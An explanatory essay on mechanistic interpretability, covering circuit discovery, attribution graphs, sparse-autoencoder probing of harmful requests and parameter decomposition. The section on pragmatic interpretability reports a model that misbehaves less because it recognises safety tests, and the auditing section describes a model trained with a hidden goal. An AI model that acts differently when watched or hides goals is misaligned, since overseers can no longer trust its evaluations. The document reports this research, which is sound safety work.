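*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that it does. The researchers searched GPT-2 for circuits that could identify the indirect object while every other connection was set to zero, and penalized each new circuit for overlapping with earlier ones. They found two that chose the right name every time, one with 1,158 connections and the other with 1,289. The two circuits shared only 96 connections, while two random selections of those sizes would share about 46.

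Chen and colleagues infer that several independent mechanisms coexist in normal use, but their own results leave some doubt. When they removed only the first circuit, the model was right just 46 percent of the time, about as often as guessing. Yet the remaining network still contained all of the second circuit except the 96 edges that the two circuits share. Either those shared edges are important, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the network is inactive. If it works only then, the search may have assembled a circuit that the model does not normally use, much as the search for a direction did. Running the search on an untrained GPT-2 would show how easily it can assemble such a circuit.

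Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, provide evidence that shared edges are important. They used a copying task in which the prompt contains a sequence such as A B C D and later repeats A B C, and the model has to produce D. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, using common words in some runs and rarer words in others, and obtained 75 circuits.

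The circuits for common and rare words looked different, but this did not show that the model copies them in different ways. Edges found with only one group of words also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most groups recovered at least 99 percent of the full circuits' performance. Repeated runs on the same group of words also produced different edges, as one would expect if the method were choosing between redundant routes.

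The team also checked that its tests could detect a real difference. It trained small networks to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, confirmed by ablation that the rules used different components, and found that the same tests distinguished the two rules. The copying case could still involve differences too small to measure, or differences between features inside a component.

The shared core of these circuits resembles the SAE latents that reappear with different seeds. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend keeping only the edges that appear in most runs. But this core may not be enough when the inputs vary more. They cite a 2024 study in which the well-known circuit for identifying indirect objects failed systematically on some ordinary inputs, and *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites another study in which circuits changed markedly when researchers paraphrased the prompts.

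One reason may be that a task doesn't reliably correspond to a single mechanism. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that examples of a single task can rely on different mechanisms, which the usual methods merge into one circuit. When researchers average over all the examples, they may miss part of a mechanism that only a few use. The paper proposes grouping examples by the computation they seem to share, but researchers then have to work out what each group has in common. Jonas and Kording faced a similar problem with their games, since no game corresponded to a single operation in the processor.

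### Attribution graphs

Anthropic studied one prompt at a time instead of averaging over a task. In March 2025 it published a method for drawing an *attribution graph*, a map of the steps that lead from a prompt to the next token. It also published case studies on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains that the graph describes a stand-in for the model. The researchers train a *cross-layer transcoder*, a relative of the SAE that reads the residual stream and uses a large dictionary of latents to imitate the output of the MLP blocks. Each latent can contribute to all later layers. On a given prompt, the researchers keep the original model's attention patterns fixed and add a correction for the transcoder's errors. The latents' effects on one another are then simple sums, which the researchers can draw as edges.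 Finally, they remove the nodes and edges with little influence on the answer and group similar latents by hand.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, begin with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas and then, together with "capital", to Austin. It also contained a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. To see whether the real model used the intermediate step, the team suppressed groups of latents in it:

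- Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but left the "say a capital" group mostly unchanged. The model named other state capitals.
- Suppressing the "capital" group weakened the "say a capital" group but left the Texas group mostly unchanged.
- Replacing the Texas group with a California group, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, made the model answer "Sacramento".

These tests are much stronger than removing a transistor. The graph predicted what would stay the same as well as what would change, and the last test produced a specific new answer. Merely memorizing "Austin" as a response to "Dallas" would not lead a model to answer "Sacramento". The researchers also chose the groups before they measured the effects.

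Another experiment tested at what point in the text a unit affects the output. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing them there and adding a latent for "green" changed the probability of the last word, but making the same changes at other positions had no effect. The team found signs of such planning in about half of the poems it examined.

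Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave them what they judged to be satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say the published cases are successes, and they think that even in these cases they captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

The graphs also depend on how closely the stand-in resembles the model. Without the errors added back, the largest transcoder for a smaller, 18-layer model led to the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts, though the easiest ones had been left out. Adding back the errors makes the outputs match exactly, but that match is guaranteed and is no evidence that the steps are the same. Ablations in the real model provide better evidence. Their effects on other latents had a correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graphs. Predictions of a change's effects were reasonably good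 one layer later and much worse many layers later.

Holding the attention patterns fixed leaves out some of the most important steps. If a story mentions Aunt Sally and later has the word "Aunt" again, the graph shows that the predicted "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model attended there because "Aunt" came before it, which is the part that needs explaining.

The units in the successful tests were also larger than single latents. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completed with "during" and looked for a general "say 'during'" latent that was active on all of them. They found none, and the latents in larger dictionaries were even narrower. The interventions therefore support the hand-made groups of latents, and the same group may consist of different latents on another prompt.

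Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire and other organizations later replicated and extended this work, according to Neuronpedia. Others have tried to make the network itself easier to divide. *weight sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes language models trained with most weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. This made the circuits easier to understand, but such models are too expensive to train at the scale of the leading ones. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* cites the result as progress toward circuits that are both simpler and rigorously faithful to the model.

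### What counts as a circuit

Researchers do not always mean the same thing by "circuit". *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines a circuit as part of the model's computational graph, whose nodes may be components, such as attention heads, or features. The forum thread *What is a circuit?* contrasts defining a circuit as a subgraph with defining it as a sequence of operations on features. A researcher can find a circuit without knowing what any feature is under the subgraph definition, but not under the other. One commenter in the thread doubts that circuits describe networks well enough for anyone to list every circuit.

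Definitions also differ in what a circuit must do. Méloux and colleagues require only a path from some inputs to some outputs, and test separately whether the circuit reproduces the network's behavior. Bayat Makou and colleagues require a sparse subgraph that recovers much of the model's performance, and acknowledge that the result depends on the method. Chen and colleagues distinguish a circuit from a *sheaf*, which must also work when researchers set everything outside it to zero.

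Such choices can decide whether a circuit passes. Many studies select particular edges but test the circuit with every outgoing connection from the components involved. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this could raise a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. When the gain is that large, most of the accuracy comes from connections outside the circuit.

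A precise definition does not solve the problem if everything satisfies it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines a circuit as a causal graph that reproduces the model's output on a task, and notes that every model has a circuit of any chosen size. Under that definition, the claim "this model has a circuit for addition" cannot be false. A falsifiable claim would specify the nodes, the maximum number of edges, the inputs on which the circuit must work, and what researchers will do to the rest of the network during the test.

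### Which warning signs circuits show

The clearest warning sign is the lack of a shared definition of a circuit. Without one, failures are easy to excuse, because a circuit that fails one test may pass another that could also be considered standard.

The large number of circuits for one task is weaker evidence against circuits as a unit than it first appears. If a network has redundant routes, as in the example with A and B, many subgraphs will be sufficient even when circuits are a good unit. Still, we can't call any one of them *the* mechanism without further evidence. Sensitivity to paraphrasing is more worrying, because a model presumably handles two wordings of the same request in much the same way. The copying experiments suggest that some of this instability affects only dispensable edges, but they did not include paraphrases.

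Circuit labels do not always share the fault of the "Donkey Kong transistor" label, which described the experiment better than the transistor. In the Dallas example, the labels correctly predicted what happened with a state that was not in the original prompt. It is unknown how often this would happen on prompts that nobody had selected. To find out, Anthropic's researchers could choose prompts in advance, write down a prediction from every graph, including the three quarters they find unsatisfying, and test all the predictions in the real model. If most predictions from the unsatisfying graphs held, those graphs would be accurate but hard to read. If most failed, the successes would be a poor guide to how the model usually works.

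## Deciding whether a failure counts against the unit, the tool or the task

Every test of a unit assumes that the unit is the right one, that the tool can find it, and that the task depends on it. A failure shows only that at least one of these assumptions is wrong. If most predictions from the unsatisfying graphs failed, critics could blame the units, while defenders could blame the transcoder that found them or say that the prompts were unsuitable.

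### Why a single failure does not refute a unit

The physicist Pierre Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, used an experiment on light to illustrate this problem. Newton thought light consisted of particles, and his theory implied that it travels faster in water than in air. Foucault found that it travels more slowly in water. Some physicists concluded that light could not consist of particles, but Duhem pointed out that the prediction also depended on assumptions about how water acts on the particles, and those assumptions could have been wrong instead. He compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to diagnose a patient from symptoms of the whole body, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take out each part and examine it.

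Duhem was writing only about physics, but later philosophers applied the argument to every science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of testing what a gene does, which also relies on beliefs about how to identify the gene and what other genes are doing.

A failed test is evidence against the unit even when the tool or the task could be at fault. Suppose researchers give the unit a 50 percent chance of being right, the tool a 50 percent chance of being good enough and the task an 80 percent chance of being suitable. If these are independent and the test succeeds only when all three hold, it has a 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 20 percent chance of success. After a failure, the chance that the unit is right falls to (0.5 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 37.5 percent, as does the chance that the tool is good enough. Someone who began 90 percent sure of the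 unit, with the same estimates for the tool and the task, would still be 84 percent sure of it and would mostly blame the tool. Reasonable people can therefore disagree about the cause of the same failure.

### Repairs that predict something new

Astronomers twice had to decide what to blame when a planet did not follow the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. For Uranus, they kept the theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling Uranus off course. Adams and Leverrier calculated where the unknown planet should be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Astronomers tried the same explanation for Mercury and proposed a planet called Vulcan, but no such planet exists. Mercury's orbit had no satisfactory explanation until Einstein's general relativity.

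The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought astronomers were right to keep Newton's theory in the meantime, but he also wanted to explain when doing so becomes unreasonable. He judged a whole *research programme*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* describes as a series of theories with a shared *hard core* of central claims. A *protective belt* of auxiliary hypotheses, such as the number of planets, surrounds the core. The programme's *negative heuristic* is the rule that when a prediction fails, scientists should change the belt and leave the core alone. Its *positive heuristic* is a set of hints about how to change the belt, such as by looking for another planet nearby.

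Lakatos calls a programme *theoretically progressive* if each new version predicts something that earlier versions and rival programmes did not. It is *empirically progressive* if some of these new predictions come true. A programme that is both is *progressive*, and any other is *degenerating*. The Neptune repair met both conditions. The Vulcan repair and the claim that candidate genes affect depression only under stress both made new predictions, but these failed. Repairs that explain a known failure and predict nothing else are worse still.

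Lakatos set no deadline for abandoning a degenerating programme, because it can recover. His test can therefore show how well a programme is doing, but it can't prove that its core is false.

In SAE research, the hard core is roughly the claim that networks represent features as directions and use only a few of them at a time. The protective belt includes the SAE's design, its dictionary size, its training text and the assumption that a given task is a fair test.

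### Detecting harmful requests in new settings

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reported a failure that researchers still interpret in different ways. They had tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful requests to a chat model, Gemma 2 9B, when the requests differed from those in the training data. A plain linear probe uses the whole activation, so it might learn accidental patterns. The team expected a probe limited to a few SAE latents to use only the relevant concepts, and so do better on unfamiliar requests.

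The team trained the probes on 4,046 prompts, with harmful requests from one public dataset and harmless ones from another. It added jailbreaks (text that gets around a model's safety training) to some of the harmful prompts. It also made some harmful-looking prompts innocuous, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The test in new settings used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with different jailbreaks and different innocuous tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals.

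The team measured how often a probe scored a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. The plain probe scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 in the new settings. Probes with a single latent could not fit even the training data. Probes with about 20 latents fitted it and also did well on new prompts of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse in the new settings, where the team had expected them to have an advantage. Fine-tuning the SAE on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

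In another experiment, the team trained a plain probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. This lowered the score by only 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompts but by 0.048 in the new settings, where the chance of ranking a pair wrongly rose from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20. The SAE had discarded information that mattered much more in the new settings.

The SAE did help in one way, by revealing an accidental difference between the two training datasets. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a latent that responded to question marks was one of the best at separating the two. The team removed this and other accidental differences before comparing the probes, which probably helped the plain probe as well.

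Smith and colleagues considered several explanations:

- "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would do badly.
- The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts in a distorted form.
- Some of the relevant directions may be missing from its dictionary.
- The SAE may represent accidental patterns as well as it represents real ones, so a probe has no reason to prefer the real ones.

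The first would mean that the task is unsuitable for a probe with few latents, or that the model's concepts are not the ones people need. The next two would be faults of the tool. The last would undermine the argument that SAEs should have helped. The team guessed that several of these were true, and was no longer sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a plain probe.

### The same failure on 113 datasets

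One task could have been a bad choice. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues ran a much broader comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), using 113 datasets with tasks such as recognizing front-page headlines and ungrammatical sentences. They also made the tasks harder by using little training data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels or inputs unlike the training data. Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both studies, so the two are not fully independent.

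Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding SAE probes would help a researcher who already had five ordinary methods. For each dataset, the researcher would pick whichever method did best on validation data. With plenty of clean data, this meant using an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes gave no advantage with scarce data or unbalanced classes either. Validation data would be misleading when labels were wrong or inputs were of a new kind, so in those cases the team compared SAE probes directly with logistic regression. The SAE probes again did no better.

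One latent seemed to detect the phrase "living room". It scored 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 when the researchers translated the prompts into French, and it did not respond to the French phrase. A person who read its description would have expected it to work in both languages.

An earlier Anthropic study had found a slight advantage for SAE probes, so Kantamneni and colleagues looked for the reason. Their probes read only the last token of each prompt, while Anthropic's used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. When they copied Anthropic's method, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2 to 19.6 percent. But the ordinary probes still read only the last token, and when the researchers gave them a good way to use the whole prompt too, the SAE share fell to 8.7 percent. Most of the gain had come from improving the SAE probes without improving the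 ordinary ones.

They did not present the results as a rejection of SAEs. They said that even the model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage.

### Whether the result counts against SAEs

Nanda argued that if SAEs gave a complete and clear decomposition of activations into concepts, the DeepMind team's SAE probes should have done better. Sam Marks of Anthropic disagreed, arguing that a probe with a few latents might not generalize much better than a plain one even if the SAE decomposed activations perfectly into concepts people understand. On this view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. A fairer test of SAEs would let people read the latents' descriptions and decide which ones the classifier may use.

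Nanda replied that he would have accepted SAE probes slightly worse than plain ones, but he thought a large gap meant the SAE had failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent is not one of the model's concepts or because the SAE was bad. He also stressed that this result alone had not changed his mind. SAEs had given disappointing results on several other tasks, such as making a model forget dangerous knowledge, and they had known faults such as absorption. Their few successes seemed contrived or were limited to discovery.

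Marks is right about the probes that used a few latents, because nobody had shown that those probes should generalize better. The objection doesn't apply to the probe trained on reconstructions. That probe could use every direction, and a perfect decomposition would have lost no information, so the probe's lower score in new settings is evidence that this SAE was incomplete.

Nanda's argument from many failures is also sound, but it counts more against SAEs than against features, because all the failures Nanda listed involved SAEs. In the earlier calculation, three failures on different tasks would lower the chance that the unit is right from 50 to about 18 percent if each test used a different tool. If every test used the same tool, that chance would fall only to about 34 percent, and more failures would barely change it, because one bad tool could have caused them all. But the chance that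 the unit and the tool are both good would fall from 25 percent to less than 1 percent.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan took a middle position. He wrote that SAEs are a neat way of making partial sense of activations, but have more in common with clustering algorithms than with a method for finding the model's "true representational directions". A company can learn a lot from sorting its customers into five clusters without believing that there are really five kinds of customer. Marks agreed, and accepted that people who had hoped to list every feature in a model and check that each was safe should probably change their minds. But Marks thought some of the evidence counted against interpretability more broadly, because there may be less need to look inside the model if an ordinary method does a job as well as an SAE.

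### Three controls

Researchers can learn more about what caused a failure by changing one part of the test at a time than by arguing further about that one failure, which is unlikely to settle the question.

| Control | If the test succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Use the same tool where researchers know the unit is right and the task depends on it | The tool works, so suspicion shifts to the unit or the original task | The tool is too weak |
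| Keep the unit and the task, but change the tool | The original tool was too weak | The unit or the task becomes more suspect |
| Keep the task, but change the unit | The original unit, or the tool that found it, was at fault | The task may not suit units of this kind |

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides the first control. The researchers generated artificial activations from 16,384 known features, each a direction in a 768-dimensional space. To make the data realistic, they made some features much more common than others and arranged many in hierarchies, so that a feature like "golden retriever" could occur only with "dog". Features were the right unit for this data, but as in the earlier tests on artificial activations, SAEs did not fully recover them. None of the five types of SAE recovered the features perfectly, and the latents were poor detectors of individual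 features. We would therefore expect poor probing results from current SAEs whether or not features are the right unit.

The DeepMind study includes something close to the second control, a plain linear probe. The probe also finds a direction, but it learns from labeled examples instead of a dictionary. It scored 0.999, so a single direction separated harmful from harmless prompts even in the new settings. This is only modest support for features, since the direction could be a mixture of many features or something the model never uses, but it rules out the explanation that no direction carries the information.

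For the third control, researchers could run the same test on single neurons. Shone and Dunlap ran a similar test on detecting harmful text, using different models and data, and found that neurons also usually did worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. This suggests that part of the gap comes from the task, which favors any method that learns from labels over one that has to pick from a ready-made list.

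The three comparisons are evidence mainly against the SAE and the task. They give little reason to reject features as the unit of analysis, but they don't show that features are the right unit either.

### Three repairs to sparse autoencoders

If the SAE is at fault, a better one should help. The results of three redesigns give some idea of whether the programme is progressive in Lakatos's sense.

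The DeepMind team suspected that its SAE had missed concepts specific to chat because the SAE's training text contained no conversations written by the model. Fine-tuning on such conversations helped, which partly supports this explanation. The team then added the prompts from the probing task to the training text. This should have helped further if missing data were still the main problem, but it made no significant difference. Resetting some of the latents so that they could learn new concepts made no significant difference either. The measurements were noisy, so a small benefit is possible, but fine-tuning on chat data fixed only part of the failure.

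**Choosing latents one at a time.** A standard SAE chooses all its active latents in a single step. A *Matching Pursuit* SAE picks the latent that best fits the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats on what remains. If choosing in a single step was what limited SAEs, the new procedure should reconstruct activations better and also find more of the true features. It did improve reconstruction, which researchers were already measuring. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that on artificial data it did this by exploiting small overlaps between directions, without learning the true features.

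**Nested dictionaries.** A *Matryoshka* SAE is the most promising of the three. Its training adds up the errors of several dictionaries, each contained in the next:

Loss = ‖**x** − **x̂**₁‖² + ‖**x** − **x̂**₂‖² + … + ‖**x** − **x̂**ₙ‖²

**x̂**₁ is the reconstruction from the smallest dictionary alone, **x̂**₂ is the reconstruction from the next size up, and so on. Some versions add a sparsity penalty at each size. Suppose "starts with S" is in the smallest dictionary and "short" is only in a larger one. The smallest dictionary still has to reconstruct the activation for "short" without the "short" latent, so "starts with S" has to be active on that word. This discourages the absorption that leaves gaps in a general latent.

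Matryoshka SAEs were designed to reduce absorption, so less absorption is not a new prediction, and better results on other tests would be more impressive. *SAEBench* (2025) reported that they were far better at separating concepts, despite slightly worse reconstruction. Some of SAEBench's tests later proved unreliable, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same pattern on artificial data, where Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best. That is a real success, though the artificial features came in hierarchies, which suit this design. The evidence from real probing tasks is weaker. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024, including Matryoshka, and found only a slight, statistically insignificant improvement over time.

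Better benchmarks would make such judgments easier. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design with three seeds each and scored them on 34 measures. Only seven measures reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several of the others, a different variant scored best with each seed. A team that tests a small repair with one seed could easily report progress that would disappear with another seed.

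### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

A research team also has to decide how long to keep repairing a tool. In December 2025, Nanda, Smith and their colleagues at DeepMind explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* why they had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. They had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and measured progress mainly by how accurately an SAE of a given sparsity reconstructed activations. They came to regret using this measure because nobody knew how much error was acceptable or what a lower error would allow them to do. They said they had learned far more from tasks such as detecting harmful intent.

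The DeepMind team now recommends choosing a *proxy task*, a measurable task on current models that stands in for a long-term safety goal, and trying the simplest methods first. Their main example, which Nanda (2025) also used in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, comes from Anthropic's safety tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0 percent of the time in these tests, partly because it was good at recognizing them. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested, the rate rose to about 8 percent. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. The direction might itself have encouraged misbehavior, though the DeepMind team doubts this. This steering vector is a direction, like the plain probe, so the example again counts against the SAE more than against directions.

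The team calls complete reverse-engineering one bet among several and does not say it is impossible. However, Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast, says Nanda thinks the most ambitious version is probably dead.

Leo Gao of OpenAI, writing in a personal capacity, defended the ambitious goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao mainly argues that future AI systems will probably be very different from current ones, and that researchers who don't know why a method works can't tell when it will stop working. Gao compares relying on such a method to fixing software by changing settings until the problem goes away.

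Gao also disputes the claim that ambitious research lacks good tests. Researchers can replace a model's activations with ones simulated from their explanations and measure how much worse the model gets, as Tigges and colleagues later did for neurons. They can also remove everything outside a circuit and check whether the circuit still works. According to Gao, every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, which leaves plenty of room for progress and makes failure easy to recognize. But researchers can't use those zero scores to choose between features, neurons and circuits, so for now they have to compare them on weaker tests.

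One commenter replied that a large model contains too much detail for people ever to understand it fully. To answer even one question with certainty, they would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere in the network that might change the answer. A critic of the pragmatic approach, commenting on the post by Nanda, Smith and their colleagues, doubted that Newton or Darwin could have predicted how their theories would be useful. The critic thought that asking researchers for results within ten years would steer them away from important discoveries.

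Lakatos's account partly supports both sides. Astronomers reasonably kept working on Newton's theory for decades even though it couldn't fully explain Mercury's orbit, so one failure is no reason to abandon the ambitious goal. But Newton's theory kept making successful predictions during that time. The DeepMind team saw few comparable successes from SAEs and had other promising work. A team can reasonably stop repairing a tool without having shown that the unit is wrong.

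### Discovery and auditing

SAEs have done better when researchers did not know in advance what they were looking for. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that this explains the mixed record. In probing and steering, researchers start with a concept and can collect examples of it, so they can use methods that learn from those examples. Those methods are not available in discovery, because researchers are still looking for the concept and have no labeled examples of it. The DeepMind team reached much the same view.

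This claim is narrower than the original, and its supporters adopted it after SAEs had failed at other tasks, so it needs new successes. In one good example, researchers studying why models make up facts found latents that seem to track whether a model can recall facts about a person or thing. Changing these latents made the model invent answers to questions it would normally decline, or decline to answer easy ones. The search for the latents had not used any information about when the model declines to answer, so this was a real test of what they did. The rhyme planning that Anthropic found with a cross-layer transcoder is another, since interventions confirmed it.

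A unit can also be less accurate and still be useful for discovery. If nine of ten leads are wrong but each takes only an hour to check, the tenth may still be worth the effort. A monitor that was wrong that often would be useless. Rajamanoharan's comparison with clustering fits this use well, because researchers can use clusters to find things to investigate even if the clusters do not match the model's own concepts.

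The evidence from auditing is harder to interpret. In a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, one group trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers tried to discover it. SAEs helped them do so, but searching the training data by meaning also worked well. The DeepMind team noted that this data included obviously suspicious documents, which the auditors of a real model might not have. Kantamneni and colleagues similarly used an SAE latent to notice that AI-written texts in a dataset usually ended with a period and human-written ones with a space, but they later found the same pattern with an ordinary probe.

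A proper audit test of SAEs would use a hidden behavior that leaves no obvious trace in the training data, and would give other auditors the same amount of time with ordinary methods. It should also include a group that uses neurons, since Shone and Dunlap found that neurons can help an auditor too.

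## Testing a rival unit on the same problem

Researchers rarely give up a unit of analysis until they have another. Hubel and Wiesel had no good alternative to grandmother cells, and many geneticists kept studying candidate genes until they could afford to search the whole genome. This is partly reasonable, since a team without a unit has nothing to measure. But a fair comparison is hard to arrange, because the people who propose a new unit usually also choose the test, and they tend to choose one that suits their unit.

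### Making the comparison fair

Researchers should test how well both units explain the same behavior in the same model. The neuron scores of 2023 and 2026 don't meet this standard because they came from different networks. Researchers should also put the same effort into improving the methods for each unit, since improving only the SAE probes made those probes look better than they were.

The two explanations also need to be compared at the same description length in bits, which the number of active units alone doesn't measure. Suppose one method uses 20 units per input from a dictionary of a million, and another uses 30 from a dictionary of a thousand. Picking one item out of a million takes about 20 bits, and one out of a thousand about 10. The first description therefore takes about 400 bits and the second about 300, although the first has fewer active units. A full count would also include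 the bits needed to specify each active unit's strength and the dictionary.

Finally, researchers should make the same intervention with both units and score it the same way. The score should not depend on either unit, which is harder to arrange than it sounds.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

One rival unit is a part of the network's weights. The case for it starts with a criticism of SAEs by some interpretability researchers, who argue that an SAE trained on one layer in isolation will find features of the activations, which describe the activations as briefly as possible. They want features of the model, which are the parts that the network's own computations use. Four examples show how these two kinds of features can differ.

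- **Structure the network ignores.** A network receives two numbers, *x* and *y*, that always fall on a complicated curve. It treats them as unrelated, but its activations still contain the curve, and an SAE will describe it.
- **The wrong pieces.** An SAE might cover a curve with 500 short segments, while later layers treat it as 100 segments, with the finest ones where precision matters most.
- **Combinations.** In the example of colored shapes, later layers might read color and shape separately or might read "blue square" as one thing. The activations could be the same in both cases.
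- **Leftovers from a computation.** Ten neurons together approximate the square of a number. The next layer reads one weighted sum of the ten, which is the square, and ignores every other direction. Nothing in the ten activations marks that sum as special.

The first example fits the finding that SAEs trained on networks with random weights still produce latents that are easy to describe.

One objection is that interventions can separate features the network uses from features it ignores, since changing an ignored feature should have no effect. The critics reply that changing a direction merely close to one the network uses would also have an effect. Another objection is that the exact choice of features matters little. Someone who finds "red square" and "red circle" has learned that the network represents red, and can add up the effects of the two. The critics answer that the same defense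 would justify using raw neurons, which contain all the information in a layer with no error. This is a good answer to anyone who says that latents are the network's own units, but it is weaker against someone who only wants a readable description, because "red square" is easier to read than a list of activations.

A third objection is that weights have no meaning by themselves, because a classifier that separates A from B may be safe or dangerous depending on what A and B are. That is true, but researchers who decompose weights can still study the inputs on which each part matters.

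The critics do not think their examples prove that activation-based methods must fail. They also accept that looking at more layers does not fully solve the problem. If a layer only rotates the curve in the first example, a transcoder trained on that layer's input and output will describe the curve too.

### Splitting the weights into components

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, proposed treating all of a network's weights as one long vector and splitting it into *parameter components*, vectors of the same length. They made three demands:

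- The components add up to the original weights.
- The network needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
- Each component is simple, which means that it involves few layers and few directions within them.

The aim is to find the shortest description of the network's mechanisms. The weights that store a fact, such as that the sky is blue, may be spread over many neurons and several layers but could still form one component. Removing that component should change the output when the network uses the fact and make no difference otherwise.

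A single layer with two inputs and two outputs shows how this works. Its weight matrix has the rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), and its input is always a multiple of (1, 1) or of (1, −1). The matrix is the sum of two components:

- P has the rows (2, 2) and (2, 2).
- Q has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

For the input (1, 1), P gives (4, 4) and Q gives (0, 0), so we can remove Q without changing the output. For (1, −1), P gives (0, 0) and Q gives (2, −2), so we can remove P. Each of these inputs needs only one component, whereas if we treated the four weights as the units, each input would need all four.

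Braun and colleagues looked for such components by using gradients to estimate how much each one affected the output on a given input. They kept only the *k* components with the largest estimates and trained the components so that these *k* could reproduce the output. The method recovered the known mechanisms in three toy models, including one that computed more functions than it had neurons and another whose functions were spread across layers.

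### Removing components at random

The first method was impractical for larger networks. Every component took up as much memory as the whole network, researchers had to guess *k*, and the method relied on gradient estimates, which are often inaccurate. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced the large components with *subcomponents*, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction in a single weight matrix. P and Q are both subcomponents.

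They also replaced the gradient estimates with a small network that predicts how important each subcomponent is on each input, from 0 to 1. During training, they multiply the subcomponent by

*m* = *g* + (1 − *g*) · *r*

where *g* is the predicted importance and *r* is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength, while one with an importance of 0 can end up anywhere from fully off to fully on. The output should stay the same in every case. A penalty on *g* pushes the predictions down, so that a subcomponent gets a high value only if the network really needs it. This method worked on all the earlier toy models and on two harder ones.

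*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) applied the same approach to GPT-2, but only to two sentences, one saying that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and the other that Tiger Woods plays golf. The decomposition used 96 subcomponents. Suppressing the directions of two of them made "basketball" much less likely, and suppressing the direction of one made "golf" much less likely, with little effect on other facts. The model still produced "Tiger Woods" when prompted for the most famous athlete in golf.

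Christensen and Smith suggest they may have found where the network stores these facts. Their edits are weak evidence for that, because researchers can change a fact by editing a place where the model does not store it. Christensen and Smith partly acknowledge this weakness.

### Removing the worst combination

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed a whole language model, though a small one with four layers and 67 million parameters. Their method, VPD, also searches for the combination of supposedly unimportant subcomponents whose removal does the most damage.

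Such a strict test rules out decompositions that are only lookup tables. Someone could build a separate component for every training input, each reproducing the model's answer on that input alone, and then add one more so that they all sum to the original weights. Each input would need only one component, but the decomposition would fail the test because leaving some of the other components on would spoil the answer.

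The model used about 10,000 subcomponents in all and about 205 for each token. With only the important ones switched on, its loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, about the same as the original model's loss 12 percent of the way through training. The search still found harmful combinations. After 20 steps, the model's predictions diverged moderately from the original's, by 0.83, and after 320 steps the divergence was 40. Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness than this, but not complete robustness, because a thorough search can exploit tiny effects from parts that hardly matter.

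Researchers have usually treated the attention head as the unit of analysis. In one layer, several heads attended to the previous token. Removing a single subcomponent that spans those heads greatly reduced their attention to recent tokens, while removing any other subcomponent of that kind had little effect, so the head seems to have been the wrong unit for this behavior.

The researchers also edited the model by hand, changing what one subcomponent writes so that the model turned emoticons into surprised faces. A conventional add-on trained on 947 examples did the same with fewer side effects, even though the researchers had picked a task that looked easy for their own method.

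### Components against transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with transcoders on the same model. They replaced all four MLP layers and measured how much the loss rose for a given number of active units. Because a VPD subcomponent and a transcoder latent differ in size, the researchers counted in three ways, including by the total number of active parameters. The loss rose less with VPD under all three counts.

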